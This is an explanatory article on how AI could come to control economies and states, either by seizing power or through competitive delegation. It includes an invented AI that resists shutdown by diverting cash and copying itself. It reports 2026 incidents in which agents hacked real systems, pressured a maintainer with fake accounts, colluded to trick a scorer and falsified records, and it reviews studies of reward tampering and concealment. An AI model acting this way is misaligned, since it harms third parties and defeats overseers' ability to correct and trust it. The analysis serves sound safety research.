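# How AI could come to hold control: competition among AI-reliant institutions and deliberate seizure by AI systems

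## What it would mean for AI to hold control, and two ways it could happen

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems trade shares, write software and answer customers, and companies and governments keep giving them decisions that people used to make. Some researchers think AI systems could end up deciding most of what happens in economies and states, but they disagree about how. On one account, AI systems seize control because it helps them reach their goals. On another, firms and states that hand more decisions to AI beat those that hand over fewer, until humans no longer decide much, even though no AI system has seized control. Two invented cases illustrate these accounts and show how similar the results can look.

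A hotel chain puts an AI system in charge of its prices, contracts and payments, and tells it to raise profits over ten years. In the third year, the owners decide to replace it. The system learns of the plan from the company's mail and acts to prevent it, because it could not raise profits once replaced. It moves cash into accounts that only it can operate, signs long contracts that name it as sole manager, and copies itself to servers the owners do not know about. When the owners order a shutdown, the hotels keep operating under the system's instructions.

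Suppose a dozen shipping companies compete on one route, and all of their AI systems do as they are told. One company lets its system set prices without waiting for a manager. It can then answer customers in seconds, while its rivals take a day, so it wins customers from them. The rivals have to do the same or close. One company then gains by handing over decisions about routes, and the rest copy it. The same happens with hiring and then with buying ships. After ten years, the managers who knew the work have retired. Any owner may still switch the system off, but a company that did so would be bankrupt within months.

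In both cases, AI systems end up running the business, and the owners have no workable way to run it themselves. The hotels are an example of goal-directed seizure, in which an AI system takes control because control serves its goal. The shipping companies are an example of selection-driven control, in which AI comes to hold control because the institutions that give it more control survive, grow or are copied by others. The shipping companies have also become AI-reliant institutions, meaning they could not perform as they do without AI.

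In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) tells a longer story, which he labels speculative, that starts like the one about the ships. People check the AI systems' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, they stop checking to save effort. A company that used to describe its advertisements in detail now just asks for a new campaign. For open-ended tasks like this, companies give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Then some of the systems begin to manipulate the people who oversee them, as in the story about the hotels, so the two ways of gaining control could occur together.

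### Power, control, delegation and alignment

Much of this literature uses "power" to mean whatever helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, computing capacity, legal authority, or force. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales adopts this usage in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and distinguishes two kinds of power. "Power to" is the capacity to do many things, and "power over" is the capacity to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done. Someone always loses when one party has illegitimate power over another, but a party can gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and the patients get better.

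This leaves a gap in a common argument. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would want some of the same means, is a claim about "power to". Bales points out that even if the thesis is true and AI systems do gather money and technology, humans would not necessarily lose out. The argument also needs the premise that the systems would, for example, take what people need, or use their means to rule people or remake the world around them.

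Control is the ability to decide what happens in a domain and to reverse a decision that turns out badly. The ability to reverse decisions matters most when they are delegated. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make, and an owner who can readily take those decisions back has handed over the work but kept control. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on people who let AI agents use their online accounts, therefore makes revocability part of its definition, because without it delegation starts to look like handing over the account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) has a more demanding definition, in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass along with the task, under clear roles and limits. Much delegation doesn't meet that standard but transfers decisions just as effectively.

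Whether an owner can take decisions back is hard to settle. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. The paper also takes it as a stable premise that an organisation can revise the limits it has set. Each shipping owner has that right but would go bankrupt by using it. Such an owner seems to have lost control of how the company works, but the degree of loss depends on what rivals do. If every owner on the route switched back on the same day, much of the penalty for doing so would disappear.

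*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition doesn't require control over the AI system, and it makes control relative to a person and a level. A shipping owner who wants only dividends still receives them, but one who wants slower ships and a human dispatch office can't get either. The claim that AI holds control is stronger than the claim that humans have lost it, because people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when fake evidence from AI tools overwhelms a court.

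An AI system is aligned with someone if it pursues what that person intends, and misaligned if it does not. The hotel system is misaligned with the hotels' owners. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define alignment in much the same way in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They distinguish it from control, because good enough safety measures might keep even a misaligned system in check. They also hold that a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable. That may be true of a single system, but it doesn't ensure that a whole sector stays controllable. In the shipping example, every system does what its company's owners intend and would stop on command. The owners might jointly want all the companies to stop racing, but nobody gave an AI system that job.

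### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three ways humans could lose power. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A system would dominate people if it commanded them for its own ends and had no need to heed theirs. A good basketball coach does not dominate the team, because the coach's power has the team's consent and is used for its benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that mean something to them. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether an electorate or a dictator would otherwise have made them.

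If the same thing happened across a whole economy, both the hotels and the ships would be cases of disenfranchisement. The hotels are also a clear case of domination, because the system directs staff and money against the owners' will. Whether the ships are one is arguable, since their systems also direct people, but on authority the owners granted and for the owners' profit. One could reply that the mere ability to direct people without regard to their interests is already domination. Bales describes this view but sets it aside for the purposes of the paper.

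Neither case has to involve incapacitation, since the crews may earn good wages and the owners may be rich. In an extreme example from Bales, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way in which humans have no say. Bales leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks it would be.

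Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. The paper sets aside the possibility that the spread of AI into ever more settings could make the world too complex for people to steer. In footnotes, though, Bales grants that many AI systems with modest goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to, much as locusts strip an area of its plants.

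### Selection among institutions and among AI systems

AI gained control of the shipping sector through selection, though no company set out to give it control. Selection is change in a population that happens because members with some traits persist or multiply more than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in success), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how well they do (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes. In a 1985 version, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the conditions necessary as well as sufficient.

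None of this requires genes. Lewontin noted that inheritance could be cultural, and that the "individuals" could be molecules or whole populations. Nor does it require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria live in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still comes to dominate. Likewise, suppose that companies that delegate heavily to AI start with a twentieth of a sector's sales and grow by 30 per cent a year, while the others grow by 10 per cent. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 19 and rises each year by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18. It passes 1 to 1 in the eighteenth year, without any company shrinking. Bankruptcies and imitation would make this happen sooner.

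Lewontin's inheritance condition, however, is about parents and offspring, and companies do not have offspring. Hendrycks uses a looser condition, retention, which requires only that later versions of a thing resemble earlier ones, so imitation is enough. On that reading, companies qualify because they differ in how much they delegate, they keep their practices from year to year and copy their rivals', and some win customers while others close.

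AI systems evolve in a more literal sense. Developers train different versions, then copy and modify the ones that do well, so some designs spread while others vanish. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe lineages of AI models that multiply when people deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing capacity and money. None of this requires an intention to reproduce. Researchers disagree about how close AI has come to dangerous evolution of this kind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their earlier warning against a critic who thinks they overstated it.

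Philosophers of biology use the term "interactor" for something that interacts with its environment as a whole and on which selection acts directly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. The term helps distinguish the two populations. The interactors on the shipping route are companies, which win or lose contracts, while those in the market for AI models are the models, which customers adopt or drop.

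The two kinds of selection support different arguments. Selection among companies or states favours whatever makes them win. If delegating decisions to AI systems makes them win, AI systems will end up making the decisions, whatever those systems are like and even if they are perfectly obedient. Selection among AI systems affects what those systems are like. It is the basis for arguing that systems which deceive people or gather power will spread, but it could also favour alignment. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping humans can benefit a lineage of AI systems if humans take care to restore the helpful ones after a breakdown and the systems still depend on humans to do so.

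The two can even conflict. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out its normal counterpart inside the cell, though a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Similarly, an AI system that was good at making managers depend on it but bad for their companies would spread from office to office, while the companies that used it would lose to those that did not.

### Active and passive loss of control

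Policy documents usually call this subject loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In what the report calls active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They may do so because somebody instructed them to or because they are misaligned. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. The report lists competition as one cause, since companies and governments may delegate more than they would like in order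 to stay ahead.

The hotels example is an active scenario, and the ships example is a passive one. The hotels example clearly involves power-seeking, which is behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping power. Whether the ships example does too depends on how strictly the term is defined. The 2025 report's chapter mostly covers active scenarios and acknowledges that passive ones have had particularly little study.

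The definition in the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It applies regardless of how that situation came about. The distinction between active and passive scenarios now appears only in a footnote, which limits the chapter to active scenarios and refers readers to a separate chapter on human autonomy for some of the passive ones.

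"Extremely costly" describes the shipping companies well, since an owner would lose the company by taking back control. "Outside of anyone's control" fits less well, since each system would obey an order to stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 definition and reads it broadly to cover both adversarial loss, where an AI system works against human control, and accidental loss. Accidental loss includes gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. Gruetzemacher proposes escalating countermeasures for adversarial loss and automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, for accidental loss. A circuit breaker suits trading programs that spiral out of control within seconds, but it is less clear how one would help a shipping company whose managers retired years ago.

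The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more narrowly, as the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, 2025). Under this definition, the shipping companies have not lost control, because every owner can still do all three.

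Much of the evidence-gathering has also been limited to active scenarios. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of AI models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The review covered only AI systems that seek power and excluded the passive and delegated routes, so the grade doesn't apply to companies that would fall behind competitors if they stopped delegating to AI.

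## The view that AI systems would seize control to serve their goals

The hotel system resisted replacement only because staying in place helped it raise profits. People who worry about AI systems seizing control to serve their goals think the same reasoning applies to capable systems in general, because a system can usually pursue any goal better if it has more power and nobody can switch it off.

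### From goals to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built for a seemingly harmless purpose, playing chess. If the robot chooses whatever actions best help it play chess, it has reason to resist being switched off, to copy itself onto other machines, and to gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro expected these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took explicit steps against them.

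The philosopher Nick Bostrom based the argument on two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system wouldn't come to share human values just by being intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means serve a wide range of goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's goals unchanged is the least obvious of these. If developers give a system a new goal, it will stop working toward its current one, so the change is a loss by the standard of the current goal. Correcting a misaligned system means changing its goal, so the system would have a reason to resist correction.

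Bales sets out the argument for expecting a takeover, drawing on Bostrom and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Some AI systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Developers may design them that way because it is useful to be able to give a system a goal, or the trait may emerge from training. Power helps with most goals, and more of it usually helps more, so these systems may keep accumulating it with no natural stopping point. Nobody has solved the technical problem of giving a capable system the goals people intend, so some systems will have goals that don't rule out harming people. Some of those systems would succeed in taking control, because they would outperform humans in many domains, might outnumber them, and would already be running parts of the economy and the armed forces.

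Only some of these steps require a planner inside the system, meaning something that represents possible futures and chooses actions based on where they lead.

Power helps with most goals, whether they belong to people, companies or chess robots. But this gives a reason to expect a system to seek power only if the system can plan, because it has to work out which means serve its goal. A system can be misaligned without planning. A spam filter that deletes invoices is doing something its owner never intended, but nobody fears that it will seize control. A system can also hold power without planning, as when people put it in charge of payments, but it would have to plan to keep that power against people trying to take it back.

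Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, is about AI systems that combine advanced capabilities with the ability to plan and enough strategic awareness to understand what they could gain from power. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
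|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
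| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these estimates is about 5 per cent. It depends heavily on the two estimates of 40 per cent, which concern how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a system that had begun to take over. If both were 80 per cent, the product would be about 21 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

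Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because of doubts about the argument and partly because people will probably act to reduce the risk. For instance, training might give systems firm restrictions on the means they use, much as a person may refuse to steal money no matter what it is for. Yann LeCun, a blunter sceptic who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

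### How many goals favour power?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and Alexander Turner and colleagues made it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small decision tree shows the idea. At the start, a system can turn left, which leads to shutdown, or right, which leads to a junction with three exits, A, B and C. Reward depends only on which of these four endpoints the system reaches.

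Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. A system that maximises reward therefore turns right under three quarters of these reward functions, though none of them gives any special weight to survival. With 99 endings on the right, it would turn right under 99 per cent of the reward functions.

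Turner and colleagues proved a general version. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward function that gives each state a number. A state's power is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose one action keeps open a copy of every outcome that another action does, plus some extra ones. Then most reward functions favour the first action, meaning that if you shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other.

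The proof covers only optimal policies, which get the most reward available. It doesn't apply to the imperfect systems that training produces, and it gives no reason to think their goals resemble randomly shuffled ones.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a perfectly rational agent gets its desires at random, and works out what it would tend to choose. Gallow finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or give it more options later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that even if goals are random, these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

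A bias toward taking over can be very small. Suppose a system can reach four final outcomes by obeying and five by taking over. Taking over is then the better choice for five ninths of reward functions, or about 56 per cent. Nobody knows how to count the outcomes open to a hotel system that obeys or to one that rebels. A defender of the argument could reply that a system that has taken over can still do everything it could have done while obeying. But a takeover can fail, and an agent that prefers to leave little to chance might not try.

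Part of the argument still holds. Shutdown removes all of a system's later choices, so a bias towards having more choices does favour staying on, and a bias towards keeping its desires would make a misaligned system harder to correct. More importantly, developers train AI systems for work that people will pay for, rather than giving them random goals. Money and staying in operation plainly help with a goal like raising profits for ten years. Selection among AI systems might also spread power-seeking goals, as Hendrycks argues. But developers also train systems to accept correction, so much depends on the empirical question of which goals and habits training produces.

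### Tests of models up to mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues went through published takeover scenarios to find the properties an AI system would need, and settled on eight. Four are agency, persuasion, self-preservation and strategic deception. The other four need some explanation:

- Autonomous replication is a system's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep the copies running.
- Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work well in training.
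- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the way a system's success is measured.
- Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether it is in a test.

They then graded each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered enough of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Some of the 19 studies dealt with more than one property, so there were 25 gradings, 20 pointing towards the property and 5 against it. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication got the lower grade of "speculative" because the only two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible".

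No study did well on the third criterion, and the two on self-preservation show why. One placed 16 models in acute crises where they faced shutdown, and found self-preserving behaviour. But the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. The other study found that a model behaved differently when told that training might change its preferences, but the effect shrank substantially when the researchers removed the explicit statement of that threat.

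Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so the sample probably leans towards striking results, yet its evidence was still graded as weak. But they point out that responsible researchers can't run the most realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, so weak evidence offers little reassurance.

The grade for situational awareness is now the most out of date. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, left OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra out of part of a study because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation.

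### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against real people and companies, which had not happened in the experiments. In July, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

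Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model still attacked in every run, even though it generally answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models, including some of OpenAI's, also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

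In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which leaves little doubt that these systems can pursue an objective over many steps. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

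Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

The details of the September cases suggest rule-breaking to finish a task more than a drive for power. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed for its next step. Money is a standard example of power, but the model stopped looking for it once it found a free alternative. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, although in most replays it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its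 task, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

An incident at OpenAI in July is harder to explain this way. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

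That is cheating on a test, though on an enormous scale. But some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds and unethical, and joined in partly from a general inclination to help their peers. None of this looks like an agent simply trying to get its own task done. The group also gained things useful for many purposes, including shared tools and administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. These were small in scale, and where agents gave a reason for the tampering, it was to fool the scorer and not people.

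The agents' behavior could still be power-seeking even though they were only trying to pass a test. The hotel system, too, took control only to do its job. If instrumental convergence is right, agents should break rules to get access, money or helpers whenever their task calls for it, and some of these agents did. Carlsmith, however, is concerned with active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways that designers did not intend, and there is much less evidence that the agents tried to maintain it. Activity around Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the intrusion had yielded little of use for tricking the scorer. Still, the shared projects outlasted some of the agents that worked on them.

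### Christiano's warning and the role of training

The agents' preoccupation with their scorer fits a worry about AI training. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern, Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

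In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, and all of them make mistakes. If work that only looks good scores as well as work that is good, training reinforces both. More capable systems can find more ways to score well without doing good work, and their work is also harder for people to check. Christiano described similar scenarios in 2019.

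Cheating on tasks is much less extreme than taking over, but Ajeya Cotra proposed how one might lead to the other in a 2022 essay that Uuk and colleagues summarise. A system that understands its situation may learn to behave well in training because good behaviour scores well, which leads people to trust and deploy it. It may later seize power because that would let it decide its own rewards permanently.

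There is some experimental evidence for the early stages of this. Denison and colleagues (2024), whose study is among the 19 in the review, trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools without being trained to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead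 of stopping it.

It is less clear whether training caused the 2026 incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion helps complete the task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. Anthropic, which can inspect its own training, found biased reasoning there. If the training tasks had directly rewarded such reasoning, one would expect it to become more common during training, but it didn't. Adding more alignment training made it less common.

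Newer models also behave better. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later Anthropic models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion.

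Christiano's three-year horizon doesn't follow from any of these findings. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has reason to tamper with the grader, but little reason to run a government. Cotra's scenario needs a system that cares about rewards well beyond the current task, and the 2026 incidents don't clearly show one. But longer tasks could also give a system reason to seek control. The OpenAI agents were working over a few days, whereas the hotel system had ten years, long enough for lasting control to be useful even to a system that cares only about its assignment.

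## The view that competition transfers control through institutions that rely on AI

The shipping companies lost control even though every AI system obeyed its owners. People who worry about this kind of outcome think the danger comes from competition between institutions, so they expect the danger to remain even if developers learn to build AI systems that reliably follow instructions.

### From Butler's machines to an economy without people

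The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist. Butler thought machines developed over generations much as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He argued that people kept giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves because it was in people's interest. He concluded that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world" without having to fight for it.

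Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them. In Lo and Zhao's model, this dependence protects people only if they direct their help to the AI systems that benefit them. Doing so takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved. His tone is satirical, but he makes the serious point that people can own their machines and still be unable to give them up. He doesn't explain why people who foresaw this dependence would let it grow.

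The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander came closer to an explanation in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program, because each replacement raises profits. An automated fund buys the company's shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

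Alexander also raises the obvious difficulty that companies need someone to pay them, and that the chain of payments should eventually lead back to a person who wants something. Alexander suggests two ways this link could break. Two companies could form a closed loop, in which one turns steel into mining robots and the other uses the robots to mine more steel. Or a hundred layers of companies could sit between a mine and a consumer, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants. If each layer were 99 per cent faithful and the errors compounded, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive. But the errors might not compound, because a supplier that makes the wrong thing loses orders. Alexander thought closed loops would form only by accident, and expected superintelligent AI to arrive before anyone could build an economy like this.

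### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put competition at the centre of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's scenario, the Production Web, humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. It unfolds in six steps:

1. Technology companies sell AI tools that study a business's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can run their staff directly, and businesses begin replacing managers, sometimes even chief executives.
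2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, which puts pressure on all of them to do so.
3. The most automated companies negotiate faster and begin trading mainly with one another. Together, companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can operate without anything from outside the group.
4. One of these companies develops AI that writes software, including better versions of the management tool. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
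5. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow the money. Courts see no harm to consumers, because goods are cheap and plentiful.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies, whose facilities are well defended. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live.

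Competition explains the first four steps well, but the last step also depends on a form of misalignment. Critch stipulates that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training tuned to produce profitable business practices. One could accept that competition would put AI in charge of most companies and still doubt that those companies would use up the oxygen.

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell return to the scenario in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI. They place it under "diffusion of responsibility", meaning that many people built the technology and none is uniquely accountable for the result. They distinguish two competitive pressures. Companies automate to work faster internally, and they prefer automated partners because deals with them close sooner. As more companies automate, fewer are willing to wait for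 a human to reply, so it becomes steadily harder for a company that still relies on people to do business.

### Why changing who acts may not change the outcome

Critch calls the competition behind this story a robust agent-agnostic process. A process is agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter who carries out which step, and robust if it continues when someone interferes with one of the participants. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. If you wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

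Critch retells the Production Web story with different participants taking the steps. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a faster version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency transform the economy within about two years.

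All the versions end the same way because competition works as a feedback loop. When people still do a task slowly, it holds up everything else, so whoever automates it gains an advantage. AI may replace managers before or after engineers, but it eventually replaces both. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI system would not stop this, since a rival could take the company's place. Critch prefers not to treat the process as an agent, and recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people and reducing competitive pressure.

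Critch wrote the variants to end the same way, so their shared ending is not evidence that a real economy would end up there. They do help show which details matter. It makes little difference whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, but every version assumes that automated companies outperform the others and that governments fail to act together. If the main trading countries enforced a common rule, the story could end differently. Critch allows for this, noting that competition has sometimes raised standards and works differently across industries.

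### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose out even if every AI system did what its operator asked. They argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. They think people underestimate how much this need matters because no society has yet existed without it. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, the need disappears, and strikes and votes lose much of their force.

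In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and production would shift to serve whoever received it. People might still be rich through shares or state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

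This may be hard to foresee, because in the paper's simple model wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument, so the argument is also hard to test early on.

States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply the law. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Its automated police would also have no conscience to stop them from following an order. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that Western states had treated people well "because they've needed us".

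The comparison with oil is imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and a future state that relies on AI might not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who agrees with the paper's conclusion, doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that taxation is the crucial link. Mowshowitz thinks people's ability to withhold their work or rebel matters more, and points out that many dictatorships have treated people badly while depending on them. That dependence has mainly forced rulers to keep enough people alive and working, and AI could remove even that protection.

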